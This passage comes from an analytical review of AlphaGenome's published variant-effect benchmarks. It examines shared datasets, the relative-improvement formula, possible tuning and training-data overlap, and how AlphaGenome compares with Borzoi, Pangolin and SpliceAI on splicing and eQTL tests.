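Two of the accessibility rows combine eight comparisons, and Avsec and colleagues state that AlphaGenome won all eight. If each of these counts separately and the reporter assays count once, the table covers 24 of the 26 comparisons. Avsec and colleagues don't identify the other two, but they report several more comparisons that could be the missing ones, such as the sign and size of eQTL effects for indels.

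### Tests that share their data

The comparisons in the table draw on about 14 datasets, and some of them use exactly the same variants. Wins on these 26 comparisons are therefore weaker evidence than wins on 26 unrelated datasets would be.

The overlap is greatest for expression. The tests of eQTL sign and effect size use the same 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue, which contain only 6,208 different variants. They also measure much the same ability, because most of the effect-size score comes from getting the direction right, which is what the sign test measures. Across the whole set, AlphaGenome's predictions have a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects, but this falls to 0.10 if you compare only the magnitudes.

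The zero-shot and supervised versions of a task also use the same variants. The three ClinVar tests use different variants, but all depend on the same archive and its labels. The data for the eQTLs, sQTLs and rare splicing variants came from GTEx donors.

The chromatin comparisons cover a narrow range of cells. Eight of the ten used lymphoblastoid cell lines, which are immune cells from blood that laboratories have adapted to grow indefinitely. These eight are three of the five effect-size datasets, all three causality datasets and both bQTL tests. For all of them, the team took AlphaGenome's predictions from tracks for a single cell line, GM12878. The other two effect-size datasets cover microglia, the brain's immune cells, and muscle cells from the heart's arteries.

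When comparisons share data, one real strength of a model, or one quirk of a dataset, can produce several wins, though sharing data doesn't in itself favour AlphaGenome.

The count also gives every win the same weight. On paQTLs, AlphaGenome scored 0.629 and Borzoi 0.621, with 613 causal variants in the test. A gap that small might well reverse with a different sample of variants, but it counts as much as the rise from 0.39 to 0.49 on eQTL effect size.

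### How relative improvement works

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the model, its bar chart showed AlphaGenome's leads on selected tasks as relative improvements. The team calculates these with one formula:

relative improvement = 100 × (AlphaGenome's score − outside model's score) ÷ (outside model's score − score from guessing)

The guessing score is 0 for a correlation, 0.5 for auROC and the share of positives for auPRC.

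In predicting the sign of eQTL effects, Borzoi has an auROC of 0.75 and AlphaGenome has 0.80. The simple relative gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. But random guessing would score 0.5, so only 0.25 of Borzoi's score reflects skill, and AlphaGenome's extra 0.05 is 20% of that. Adjusting for chance is sensible because otherwise the models would look closer than they are in every auROC comparison.

The next table applies the formula to other tests, using the rounded scores in the paper, so the percentages are approximate.

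| Test | Outside model | AlphaGenome | Guessing | Simple gain | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of eQTL effects | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6.7% | 20% |
| Size of eQTL effects | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0 | 26% | 26% |
| Causal eQTLs, supervised | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5.6% | 19% |
| ClinVar, deep intronic and synonymous | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.017 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| ClinVar, missense | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.049 | 12.5% | 18% |
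| MFASS | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.038 | −5.6% | −6.0% |

The two ClinVar rows show the main drawback of relative improvement. AlphaGenome leads by 0.02 in both, but that is a 3% improvement in one and 18% in the other, because the outside models scored much lower on missense variants. A large percentage can therefore mean that AlphaGenome is very good or that the other model was barely better than guessing. The missense percentage mostly reflects the other model's weakness, since AlphaGenome's score of 0.18 is still poor.

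The choice of metric also affects the size of AlphaGenome's lead, as the track tests show. In the preprint, Avsec and colleagues reported that AlphaGenome beat ChromBPNet by 8% on ATAC-seq and 19% on DNase-seq at predicting the total signal in a region. In the Nature article, they instead highlight how well the models predicted the shape of the signal within the region, where the leads are 1.6% and 9.5%. Both metrics are reasonable, and AlphaGenome leads on both.

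### Which score the 25.5% belongs to

Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome improves on Borzoi by 25.5% at predicting the sign of eQTL effects, but their published scores, 0.80 for AlphaGenome and 0.75 for Borzoi, give an improvement of 20%. Rounding cannot explain all of the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded scores, just under 0.805 and 0.745, would give only 24.5%.

The effect-size scores fit much better, since going from 0.39 to 0.49 is an improvement of about 25.6%. The team's labels also support this reading, because they describe five of the accessibility tests as tests of direction even though each score is a correlation with signed effect sizes. If the team labelled the eQTL tests the same way, "sign prediction" in the article's summary of results would mean the effect-size test.

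So the 25.5% lead is almost certainly for predicting effect size, and the lead for predicting sign alone is nearer 20%. This assumes that the team applied its formula to the same averages across tissues reported in the text. The models rank the same either way.

### From 24 to 25

AlphaGenome matched or beat earlier models in 24 of the 26 comparisons in the preprint and in 25 in the Nature article. Neither version identifies the comparison that changed. Most likely, the team reclassified a near-tie as a match.

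The preprint's summary chart covers 17 comparisons, some of them averages, and AlphaGenome trails in two, by 5.7% and 1.1%. The 5.7% deficit is probably the MFASS result, because the rounded MFASS scores give a deficit of 6.0% and the Nature article still reports that AlphaGenome loses to Pangolin on MFASS. The comparison behind the 1.1% deficit still has to be identified.

The best candidate for the 1.1% deficit is the zero-shot test of causal eQTLs, where both versions of the paper describe AlphaGenome's performance as comparable with Borzoi's. AlphaGenome's auROC on that test is 0.68, so a 1.1% deficit would put Borzoi at about 0.682. The CAGI5 reporter assays are another possibility, because the team also describes AlphaGenome's zero-shot performance on them as comparable with Borzoi's.

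A new experiment probably isn't the reason, because the text of the preprint and the Nature article gives the same scores for the variant tests, including those for eQTLs, ClinVar, MFASS, paQTLs and the reporter assays. The Nature article's wording is more modest than the preprint's. It no longer calls the eQTL gains significant, and it describes the enhancer results as competitive instead of state-of-the-art.

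It is fair to count a gap of 0.002 as a match, but by the same standard the narrow paQTL win is close to a tie. "Matched or exceeded" covers both results, so 25 of 26 is best read as one clear loss and an unstated number of ties among the other 25.

### Who chose the tests and ran the other models

Google DeepMind's researchers chose the tests, ran the outside models and counted the results. A team that tests its own model can favour it without meaning to, for example by leaving out tasks where it does badly.

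The main safeguard is that the team took most of the tests from other groups, including its competitors. The sQTL, paQTL and causal eQTL tests build on datasets from Borzoi's developers, and the accessibility and binding tests come from the ChromBPNet paper. The test of rare splicing variants follows AbSplice's procedure. Any bias in these datasets is probably towards the model whose developers assembled them.

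David Kelley, who helped develop the competing models Basenji and Borzoi, had no obvious reason to favor AlphaGenome. He endorsed the tests but was fairly restrained about the gains, telling Scientific American that AlphaGenome seems to have pushed the field forward "a little bit" on "all the best evaluations we have".

Avsec and colleagues altered one of Borzoi's tests. In the original set, causal eQTLs and controls tended to lie at different distances from the gene's start, so a model could do well from distance alone. They rebalanced the controls and confirmed that distance no longer predicted which variants were causal. This improved the test, but scores from different papers are therefore not comparable. Borzoi's developers had reported an auROC of 0.794 for causal eQTLs, while Borzoi's supervised score on the altered test is 0.71.

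Some choices of comparison model are more debatable. For enhancer–gene links, the summary chart compares AlphaGenome with Borzoi, which it outperforms. The extended version of ENCODE-rE2G, which its developers trained specifically for this task and cell line, is a stronger tool than Borzoi. AlphaGenome came within 1% of it without such training, which is impressive but is a tie rather than a win. The team reports this result in the text but not in the chart.

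The 26 comparisons also leave out some things that users care about. The six kinds of task that the team lists for them do not include trait prediction, although the team separately tested variants associated with diseases and other traits. The team had not tested the model on individual people's genomes, and it describes predicting from these as a known weakness of models like this.

As for running the competitors, the team used the public versions and generally took care over the details:

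- Borzoi has no output for some GTEx tissues, so the team averaged its predictions for related ones.
- They used AlphaGenome's scoring method for Borzoi's eQTL predictions, after finding that it gave very similar results to the best method its developers had published.
- They retrained AbSplice on the same split of the data as AlphaGenome's supervised model.
- On MFASS, they changed how every model's splice-site scores entered the calculation because this improved all of them, and AlphaGenome still lost.

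AlphaGenome has an advantage in one comparison, the bQTL tests for the transcription factor SPI1. It has an SPI1 track for GM12878, the standard reference cell line for this type of cell, whereas Borzoi's closest match is a different line. Part of AlphaGenome's lead could therefore come from better-matched training data rather than a better model.

On the eQTL, enhancer and reporter tests, the team also compared a single AlphaGenome model with an averaged ensemble of Borzoi models. Averaging helps Borzoi, but AlphaGenome's student model was trained on the outputs of 64 teacher models, so it already has much of the benefit of an ensemble. The accuracy comparison is therefore reasonable, and AlphaGenome needs fewer runs per variant. In some of the splicing track tests, AlphaGenome was the ensemble, with four models averaged and compared with SpliceAI and DeltaSplice.

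### Overlap with the training data

The teacher models were trained on the measured tracks around every test variant, but not on the variants' measured effects. The mutated sequences used to distill the student model were labeled only with the teachers' predictions, so no training example paired an alternative allele with a laboratory result.

Having seen the region could still help a model identify causal variants, because these tend to lie in active regulatory DNA. A model that had memorised where chromatin is open in real cells could rank them above many controls without knowing what the changed letter does. This would barely help it predict the sign of an effect, because knowing that a region is open doesn't tell you whether a variant will open it further or close it.

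Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the eQTL results. In zero-shot tests, AlphaGenome clearly leads on sign and effect size but roughly ties with Borzoi on causality, where memorising would help most. The outside models were also trained on much of the reference genome. Each of Borzoi's standard training splits covers six of the genome's eight sections, so its exposure to the genome differs from AlphaGenome's only in amount.

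The overlap is more direct for splicing. To score a variant's effect on splice junctions, AlphaGenome uses a list of splice sites that combines its own predictions with sites observed in RNA-seq data. Some of that data comes from GTEx, which also supplied the sQTLs, so if a common variant creates a new splice site, that site may already be on the list.

The team's filtering should prevent this for rare variants, because it keeps a GTEx junction only if at least about a tenth of the samples contain more than one read from it, and the variants in the abnormal-splicing tests occur in at most two people. Even for common variants, the list does not show which allele uses a site, so the advantage is probably small.

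The team could check this directly by training the teachers and student without certain sections of the genome, as it did for its ablations, and comparing accuracy on variants inside and outside those sections.

### Tuning on variant tests

The team also used variant tests to make decisions about the model. They pretrained it for 15,000 steps to balance accuracy on tracks against zero-shot accuracy on variants, and they chose the 19 recommended scorers by how well they performed on the evaluation tasks. Both choices could inflate the final results if the team tuned and tested on the same variants.

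To prevent that, Avsec and colleagues divided the variants by chromosome. For zero-shot tests, they reported results only on variants from eight chromosomes: 3, 6, 9, 12, 16, 18, 19 and 21. These contain about a third of the fine-mapped eQTLs. They developed the model and its scorers on variants from the other 14 numbered chromosomes and the X. The supervised tests use the same eight chromosomes, and the team split the rest between training and validation. Dividing by chromosome is safer than picking variants at random, because neighbouring variants often share the same regulatory DNA and a random split would put them in both the development and test sets.

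Because of the split, the team couldn't tune on the test variants, but it could still tune to the kind of data they come from. An eQTL on chromosome 3 comes from the same GTEx donors, laboratory methods and fine-mapping as one on chromosome 1, so a scorer that suits the quirks of GTEx data on one chromosome will also suit them on the other. The outside models' developers could have tuned their methods to these datasets in the same way, especially where they had built the tests. They couldn't have done so for the ClinVar sets that the AlphaGenome team assembled from a March 2025 release.

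How much this tuning helped AlphaGenome is unclear. It could plausibly explain some of the model's 0.02 lead in auPRC on the ClinVar tests, where Pangolin and DeltaSplice had no comparable tuning. It is much less likely to explain the rise in correlation from 0.39 to 0.49 on eQTL effect sizes, particularly because Borzoi performed about equally well with AlphaGenome's scorer and its own.

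## Tests on splicing

Seven of the 26 variant tests concern splicing, where specialized tools were particularly strong before AlphaGenome. Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome came first in six of them and that Pangolin outperformed it in the seventh. Splicing errors can cause serious inherited diseases, including spinal muscular atrophy and some forms of cystic fibrosis.

### Sites, usage and junctions

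In a gene with three exons, the cell might join exon 1 to exon 2 and exon 2 to exon 3 in 90% of the RNA. In the other 10%, it skips exon 2 and joins exon 1 directly to exon 3. A model can describe this splicing at three levels of detail.

AlphaGenome's most basic splicing prediction is where the splice sites are. For every letter of DNA, it predicts the probabilities that the letter is a donor or an acceptor on either strand, or not a splice site. These probabilities are the same for every tissue.

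A model can also predict usage, which is how often the cell uses a splice site rather than skips it. Avsec and colleagues define usage as the number of RNA reads that use the site, divided by the number that either use or skip it. If 90 reads use exon 2's acceptor and 10 skip it, the usage is 0.9. AlphaGenome predicts usage separately for 367 tissues and cell types.

The most detailed level is the splice junction, meaning which donor the cell joins to which acceptor, and how often. For example, 90% of the reads that start at exon 1's donor might go to exon 2 and 10% to exon 3. Geneticists call this share PSI5, and the corresponding share for an acceptor PSI3.

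Junction predictions matter most when a variant disrupts splicing. For example, if a variant weakens exon 2's acceptor so that the acceptor's usage falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the cell might skip the exon, use another acceptor nearby or leave the whole intron in the RNA, each with a different effect on the protein. The drop in usage is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. Predicted junctions can directly reveal a skipped exon or the use of another acceptor. A retained intron has no junction, so it shows up as missing junctions and extra RNA-seq coverage in the intron.

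### How AlphaGenome predicts a junction

A megabase of DNA contains about a trillion possible pairs of letters, far too many to score, so AlphaGenome scores only pairs of likely splice sites. Pretraining uses sites that appear in RNA-seq data, up to 512 on each strand, and distillation uses the 512 sites to which the teacher model gives the highest probability. To score a variant, AlphaGenome uses observed and predicted sites in the genes that overlap the variant, up to 256 donors or acceptors. It uses the same list for both alleles, so a site that exists with only one allele still has a predicted value for both.

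For every site on the list, the model has a row of numbers describing the position and its surroundings. It reduces this row to 512 numbers, adjusts them for each tissue and encodes the site's position in them, so that the prediction for a pair of sites can depend on the distance between them. To predict the read count for a junction, it multiplies each of the donor's numbers by the matching number for the acceptor, adds up the products and makes the total positive.

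For example, a donor might have the numbers 2 and 1, one acceptor 3 and 0, and another acceptor 1 and 1. Multiplying the donor's numbers by the matching numbers for each acceptor and adding the results gives 6 for the first acceptor and 3 for the second, so the model predicts more reads joining the donor to the first.

Training compares these predictions with real junction counts on how each donor's reads divide among acceptors, how each acceptor's reads divide among donors, and how many reads each site has in total. The shares get five times the weight of the totals, which pushes the model to learn how sites compete.

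The calculation makes exon skipping harder to predict. The count for joining exon 1 to exon 3 depends only on the numbers for those two sites. If a variant breaks exon 2, the predicted count for the skipping junction can rise only if those numbers change, even though the variant leaves the DNA letters at both sites unchanged. The model therefore has to carry information about the damage from exon 2 to its neighbours, often across long introns, and it uses the transformer to do this.

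### The composite splicing score

AlphaGenome has a separate scorer for each of the three levels. The site scorer takes the largest change in splice-site probability anywhere in the gene, and the usage scorer takes the largest change in usage. Both run from 0 to 1. The junction scorer takes the largest log fold change in any junction, ignoring its sign, and this rarely goes much above 5. To put the three on a similar footing, Avsec and colleagues divide the junction score by 5 before adding them up:

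composite score = site score + usage score + junction score ÷ 5

If a variant lowers a site's probability from 0.95 to 0.15, lowers its usage from 0.9 to 0.2 and changes one junction by a log factor of 3, its composite score is 0.8 + 0.7 + 3/5, or 2.1. A variant that has no effect scores 0, and one that eliminates a strong site scores close to 3.

The composite score measures only how much splicing changes, so a variant that creates a splice site can get the same score as one that destroys a site. Anyone who wants to know what happens to the RNA has to look at the tracks. The team set the weights by making a sensible guess about scale and did not fit them to labelled variants.

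Much of AlphaGenome's performance on splicing seems to come from its junction scorer. Used alone, this scorer beat the earlier models on every splicing test except MFASS and the ClinVar test of deep intronic and synonymous variants.

### Exon skipping in *DLG1*

Avsec and colleagues illustrate the three levels with a four-letter deletion in the gene *DLG1* on chromosome 3. RNA from a GTEx tibial artery sample from someone with this deletion shows that the cells skip an exon.

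AlphaGenome's predictions for the same tissue all agree. The deletion substantially reduces the predicted usage of the exon's splice site. The predicted junctions that normally connect the exon to its neighbours disappear, and a new junction that bypasses the exon appears. Predicted RNA-seq coverage over the exon also drops sharply. SpliceAI or Pangolin would probably flag this deletion too, but neither predicts the bypassing junction, so the user would have to infer that the exon is skipped.

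The team's other example is a single-letter change in *COL6A2* that destroys one splice donor site and creates another, which makes the exon longer. The predicted junctions again match those in RNA from a GTEx participant with the variant. The team selected both examples, so they are weak evidence of accuracy, like the *APOL4* variant.

### Two tests from GTEx donors

The seven tests use six sets of variants, because the splicing-outlier set appears in two tests. The last column gives the auPRC from guessing.

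| Variants | Source of the labels | Positives | Negatives | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sQTLs | Fine-mapping in GTEx | 21,514 | 21,514 | 0.50 |
| Splicing outliers | Rare variants near abnormal junctions in GTEx | 5,819 | Over 1 million | Under 0.006 |
| ClinVar, deep intronic and synonymous | Clinical classification | 1,628 | 95,269 | 0.017 |
| ClinVar, splice region | Clinical classification | 7,155 | 47,354 | 0.13 |
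| ClinVar, missense | Clinical classification | 5,108 | 100,031 | 0.049 |
| MFASS | Laboratory experiment | 1,040 | 26,464 | 0.038 |

In the sQTL test, each positive example pairs a fine-mapped causal variant with one of 49 tissues. Borzoi's developers matched the controls for distance to a splice site, so a model can't do well just by favouring variants close to one. AlphaGenome had the highest auPRC both for variants within 10 kb of the nearest splice site and for those within 200 bp.

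The team scored SpliceAI, Pangolin and DeltaSplice using only their predictions within 2 kb of the variant, whereas AlphaGenome's scores cover the whole gene. If a variant is 8 kb from the nearest known splice site, the three models' scores can only reflect a new site close to the variant. The window limits them less than it seems to, because a model with a 10-kb input can't detect effects more than about 5 kb from a variant. The window therefore hides only effects between 2 and 5 kb away. AlphaGenome also leads on variants within 200 bp of a splice site, which is always inside the window.

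A window of 2,000 letters on either side is wide compared with those in everyday use. *Integrating single-cell sQTL mapping with deep-learning splicing prediction identifies causal variants* (2026), a study of immune responses to influenza, ran Pangolin with only 100 letters on either side. A wide window might make the scores slightly less accurate, because each score is the largest change predicted across about 4,000 positions, and a stray prediction far from a harmless variant can inflate it. Comparing several widths would show whether this matters.

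The splicing outliers are rare variants, each with a frequency below 0.1%, which makes them closer to what a clinical laboratory deals with. Following AbSplice's procedure, the team looked for GTEx donors whose RNA contains a highly abnormal junction, such as one that skips an exon, and then for rare variants that the same donor carries within 250 bp of that junction.

These labels are noisier than the sQTL labels. If someone has two rare variants near the same abnormal junction, the procedure can label both as positives, though probably only one is responsible. Some abnormal junctions may have no nearby genetic cause. Such mislabeling lowers the best score any model could reach. Positives are also rare, at fewer than six per thousand variants, so even a good model will rank many negatives near the top.

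AlphaGenome came first on the outliers in both versions of the test, beating Pangolin in the zero-shot version. For the supervised version, the team trained a small classifier on AlphaGenome's splicing and RNA-seq scores, plus GTEx data on whether the tissue normally uses the splice site. This classifier beat the retrained AbSplice. Because AbSplice already combines several tools, this result is the more useful of the two. It suggests that one model's outputs can replace those tools, at least for variants close to a junction. The test's 250-bp limit excludes more distant variants.

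### ClinVar

From ClinVar's release of 23 March 2025, Avsec and colleagues kept variants with at least one review star, a basic quality mark. They counted "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" as positives and "benign" and "likely benign" as negatives, then divided the variants into three classes:

- Deep intronic and synonymous variants lie more than 6 bp into an intron, or more than 3 bp into an exon without changing the protein's amino acids. AlphaGenome scored 0.66 and Pangolin 0.64.
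- Splice-region variants lie within those distances of a splice site. AlphaGenome scored 0.57 and Pangolin 0.55.
- Missense variants change one amino acid. The team kept only those that AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model of protein changes, rates as likely benign. AlphaGenome scored 0.18, and DeltaSplice and Pangolin both scored 0.16.

The missense test is based on the idea that if a variant causes disease but its amino acid change is harmless, splicing may be the reason. But AlphaMissense makes mistakes, and many of the 5,108 positives may damage the protein in ways it missed. Splicing models shouldn't detect those variants, which is probably a large part of why every score is so low. The splice-region class has a similar problem, because it includes missense variants that could cause harm by changing the protein, without affecting splicing.

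A lead of 0.02 in all three classes is small. A rough standard error for an auPRC of *p* with *n* positives is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The counts in the table appear to cover all chromosomes, and the eight test chromosomes hold roughly a third of the genes. That would leave around 540 positives in the deep intronic and synonymous class, giving a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the lead. For the other two classes, the standard error is about 0.01.

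This calculation overstates the uncertainty because both models rank the same variants, so the gap between them varies less than either score. It also understates the uncertainty, because many ClinVar variants come from the few genes that laboratories test most, which makes them less independent than the formula assumes. The leads on splice-region and missense variants are probably real, but the lead on deep intronic and synonymous variants could well disappear in another sample.

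Even a real lead of this size would change little for a laboratory. If precision averages 0.66 instead of 0.64, a laboratory that follows up 100 flagged variants would find about two more harmful ones. A gap of 0.02 is also unremarkable because training differences can noticeably shift the predictions of models of the same type. *OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI enabling easy retraining* (2025) describes a retrained version of SpliceAI with practically the same design. Its developers compared how much each DNA letter around 200 splice sites affected the two versions' predictions, and the median correlation was 0.857.

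### Did earlier predictors help to set the labels?

Standard guidelines for classifying variants let laboratories count a computer prediction as supporting evidence. Testing SpliceAI on the resulting labels is therefore partly circular, because laboratories may have relied partly on its scores when they labeled some variants "pathogenic" or "benign".

Predictions also affect which variants people investigate. In *Intronic branchpoint-to-acceptor variants underlying inborn errors of immunity* (2025), for example, several scores, including those from SpliceAI and Pangolin, flagged all the intronic variants of two types as possibly pathogenic. That study also examined patients' RNA, which is much better evidence, but ClinVar contains many variants for which nobody has examined RNA from patients.

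Any such bias should favour the older tools. AlphaGenome came out in June 2025, after the ClinVar release, so its predictions can't have influenced the labels directly. It may still benefit indirectly, because any model that tends to agree with SpliceAI will look better on labels that SpliceAI helped to set. All the absolute scores could therefore be too high, while AlphaGenome's lead is more likely too small than too large. The circularity doesn't seem overwhelming, since Pangolin, rather than SpliceAI, was the strongest outside model in two of the three classes and tied with DeltaSplice in the third. A cleaner test would use only variants with RNA evidence, or those that laboratories classified before SpliceAI appeared in 2019.

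Clinical collections are also heavily biased towards mutations in the best-known splice-site positions, as Smith and Kitzman (2023) describe in *Benchmarking splice variant prediction algorithms using massively parallel splicing assays*. Any tool can recognize these mutations, so high scores on such collections may not carry over to harder variants. Avsec and colleagues probably avoided the worst of this bias, because they kept only variants that ClinVar annotates as intronic, synonymous or missense, and ClinVar normally lists changes to the two essential letters at each end of an intron separately. Leaving out those changes would also help to explain why the best score near splice sites is only 0.57.

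### Why AlphaGenome loses on MFASS

MFASS is the only one of the seven tests whose labels come directly from an experiment. Researchers built thousands of minigenes, short artificial genes that each contain one human exon and a little of the intron on either side. They put the minigenes into one human kidney cell line, sorted the cells by a fluorescent signal that depends on whether the RNA includes the exon, and sequenced them. They compared minigenes that differed by one letter to measure the effects of 27,733 variants in or beside 2,339 exons. A variant counts as splice-disrupting if it changes the exon's inclusion by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

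On MFASS, Pangolin scored 0.54, AlphaGenome 0.51, and SpliceAI and DeltaSplice 0.49 each. Linkage between variants and clinical opinion cannot affect the MFASS labels. *IsoAlign* (2026), which presents a model that aligns DNA with protein sequences, reuses the AlphaGenome team's MFASS and ClinVar splice-region tests and calls MFASS particularly reliable for this reason. AlphaGenome's loss to Pangolin therefore deserves more attention than one result in 26 normally would.

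The explanations that follow are conjecture. One is that the minigene lacks nearly all the DNA that AlphaGenome takes as input. Suppose a natural exon tolerates a mutation because of a helpful sequence 500 letters away. A model that has learned this will correctly predict little change in the genome, but the prediction will be wrong for the minigene, which lacks that sequence. Two facts count against this explanation. SpliceAI and DeltaSplice also take short inputs and still did worse than AlphaGenome, and Pangolin's own input is much longer than the piece of DNA in a minigene.

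Junction prediction may also be less useful here because the exon in a minigene has only two fixed neighbours to join, without the competition between sites that occurs in the natural gene. That fits with the junction scorer not beating the earlier models on MFASS, though it beat them on most other tests. But the team's MFASS score also includes site and usage predictions, so weak junction predictions can't fully explain the result.

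The choice of cell line seems a less likely explanation. The experiment used a single line, while the team averaged AlphaGenome's scores across tissues, but Pangolin had no output for that line either.

Pangolin may simply be very good at predicting splicing from the sequence in and around an exon. In *Predicting RNA splicing from DNA sequence using Pangolin* (Zeng and Li, 2022), it averaged an auPRC of 0.85 at locating splice sites, compared with 0.77 for SpliceAI. This strength would help it in an experiment that removes everything except the exon and its immediate surroundings.

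Chance could also account for part of the gap. The test includes about a third of the 1,040 positives, so the standard error of each score is nearly 0.03, about the size of AlphaGenome's deficit. This loss therefore calls for almost as much caution as the small leads on ClinVar. Giving every model the minigene's own sequence instead of the natural genome would directly test the first two explanations.

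### A larger experiment by an outside group

AlphaGenome has since had a similar result in a much bigger experiment. In *BEND 2.0*, Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) tested models on OpenSplice, a dataset that gives the measured change in exon inclusion for each of 590,104 mutations in 466 genes. Anyone can look up these changes by exon, next to ClinVar data, in the *OpenSplice ExonExplorer*. The group works mainly at the University of Copenhagen and developed none of the leading models in the comparison.

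The score was Spearman's correlation between predicted and measured effects within each gene, averaged across genes. AlphaGenome received two scores, one using its own splicing outputs and the other using a linear head, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The weights were fitted to OpenSplice data from other genes.

| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| SpliceAI | 0.674 |
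| AlphaGenome, fitted head | 0.650 |
| AlphaGenome, own outputs | 0.621 |
| NTv3 (650 million parameters), fitted head | 0.564 |
| Small network trained only on OpenSplice | 0.488 |
| Repeat measurements | 0.809 |

NTv3, another generalist, learned from raw DNA as well as from genome tracks. SpliceAI, from 2019, beat both generalists without any fitting. The comparison did not include Pangolin, so it is unclear whether Pangolin would have beaten SpliceAI.

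The OpenSplice result is fairly strong evidence that AlphaGenome is not the best tool for every splicing question. It conflicts with part of the MFASS result, where AlphaGenome was slightly ahead of SpliceAI, but this may be because the two tests use different measures. On MFASS, a model has to pick out strong disruptions from a pool of many exons, while on OpenSplice it has to rank all the mutations within one gene, including those with mild effects. A model could be good at recognizing which exons are easily disrupted but weaker at ranking the mutations within each one.

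The fitted head raised AlphaGenome's correlation from 0.621 to 0.650, so the model contains some useful information about splicing that is missing from its standard outputs. All the models fall well short of the 0.809 correlation between repeat measurements, which suggests they could still improve a lot.

Bjerregaard and colleagues then applied the heads they had fitted on OpenSplice, unchanged, to 4,618 mutations in 88 other genes from a different experiment, COMPASS. The heads for AlphaGenome and NTv3 did about as well there as SpliceAI and AlphaGenome did with their own outputs. At least some of what the heads had learned from OpenSplice therefore applied beyond that experiment, and SpliceAI's advantage over AlphaGenome had mostly disappeared.

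### Pairs of mutations

COMPASS also includes pairs of mutations in the same gene, which makes it possible to test interactions. An interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects don't explain:

interaction = combined effect − (effect of first mutation + effect of second mutation)

For example, if two mutations each reduce an exon's inclusion by 10 percentage points and together reduce it by 35, the interaction is −15 points.

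NTv3's predictions had a correlation of 0.409 with the effects of single mutations and 0.500 with those of pairs, but only 0.046 with the interactions between paired mutations. Bjerregaard and colleagues found the same pattern in the models with their own splicing outputs. A model can evidently predict the effects of pairs quite well by adding up two separate effects. Measurement noise partly explains the low correlations for interactions, since repeat measurements of them had a correlation of only 0.171, but the models did much worse than that.

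Most of the 26 tests score one variant at a time against the reference genome, so they can't reveal a weakness in predicting the combined effects of variants. These combined effects sometimes matter in patients. The study of inherited immune disorders describes a patient with a harmful variant in *DOCK8* and a second change next to it that reverses the damage. SpliceAI correctly predicted that the second change would cancel the effect of the first, so models can predict at least some clear cases.

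### Predicting the outcome

Newer models have also begun to compete with AlphaGenome at describing whole transcripts (complete RNA molecules with a particular set of exons). *MIMIC* (2026) presents a model that handles DNA, RNA and proteins together. On individual splice sites, its auPRC was 1% higher than AlphaGenome's and 3% higher than SpliceAI's. On the splice patterns of particular transcripts, it led AlphaGenome by 6% and SpliceAI by 5%, which would put SpliceAI slightly ahead of AlphaGenome. MIMIC's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and the task was to find normal splice sites, so the results don't show which model is best at predicting the effects of variants.

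For someone interpreting a patient's variant, how splicing changes can matter as much as whether it changes. The immune-disorder study compared SpliceAI's and Pangolin's predictions with patients' RNA. Both models correctly predicted that one variant in *SH2D1A* would make cells skip exon 2. For the harmful *DOCK8* variant, both predicted that the RNA would gain three letters, but it actually gained four. Three extra letters would add one amino acid to the protein, whereas four shift the reading frame, so the cell misreads everything that follows.

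A ranking test would count the *DOCK8* prediction as a success because both tools flagged a variant that does disrupt splicing. The seven tests in the AlphaGenome paper work the same way. They reduce each variant to a single disruption score, so they don't measure whether AlphaGenome predicts the right junction, even though predicting junctions is its clearest advantage over SpliceAI and Pangolin. Comparing its predicted junctions with RNA from a few hundred patients would test that advantage directly.

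## Tests on how much a gene is expressed

AlphaGenome led the older models by only 0.02 on the ClinVar splicing tests. It has a much larger lead over Borzoi at predicting how a known causal variant changes a gene's expression, but only a small lead at identifying which variant is causal.

### Three tasks on GTEx variants

Avsec and colleagues set three tasks using fine-mapped eQTLs from GTEx. In each task, the model's prediction is its expression score for the gene and tissue in question.

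In the sign task, the alternative allele raises expression in 9,759 of the 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue and lowers it in the other 7,916. Always predicting lower expression, on the assumption that mutations do damage, would therefore be right only 45% of the time.

For the coefficient task, which uses the same combinations, the team calculates a Spearman correlation in each of 49 tissues and averages them, giving more weight to tissues with more eQTLs. Many effects appear in several tissues, so the 17,675 combinations come from only 6,626 variant-gene pairs. Each pair therefore counts 2.7 times on average, and a model that predicts the direction of an effect correctly in one tissue will usually do so in the others.

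For the causality task, the team rebalanced Borzoi's controls so that distance from the gene's start would not reveal which variants were causal. They took the logarithm of each distance, split the range into ten bins of equal width and removed controls at random until each bin had as many controls as causal variants. This left 21,342 examples, half of them causal. Some controls may still have a real effect that was too small for GTEx to detect.

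### Results against Borzoi and Enformer

AlphaGenome scored 0.49 to Borzoi's 0.39 on the coefficient task, and its auROC on the sign task was 0.80 to Borzoi's 0.75. An auROC of 0.80 means that, given a variant that raises expression and one that lowers it, AlphaGenome scores the first higher 80% of the time.

Avsec and colleagues found these gains in most GTEx tissues, at most distances from the gene and in most kinds of regulatory DNA, so no single group of variants explains them. They also tested Enformer, but because it has no RNA-seq output, they fitted an extra layer that converts its predictions at each gene's start into GTEx expression. Borzoi was still the best of the older models.

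AlphaGenome also beat Borzoi on both tasks for insertions and deletions (indels). The indel test has 2,645 combinations of variant, gene and tissue, of which 1,535 involve deletions. AlphaGenome's student model was trained on random indels during distillation, which may have helped.

On the causality task, AlphaGenome's auROC was 0.68, about the same as Borzoi's. The team then trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many small decision trees, on the sizes of AlphaGenome's scores for all its types of output. This reached 0.75, compared with 0.71 for a random forest trained on Borzoi's scores. Using only AlphaGenome's RNA-seq scores gave a worse result, so outputs such as accessibility contain information about causality that the expression score lacks.

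The gap of 0.04 between the two forests may come partly from how the models' predictions were scored. For outputs other than RNA-seq, the team scored Borzoi with the method its developers published, which combines changes across the whole 524-kb window. Most of AlphaGenome's chromatin scores cover only a few hundred letters around the variant, where a real effect is easier to separate from noise. AlphaGenome's forest may also have used scores for how active the surrounding DNA is, which can help identify causal variants without any information about what the changed letter does.

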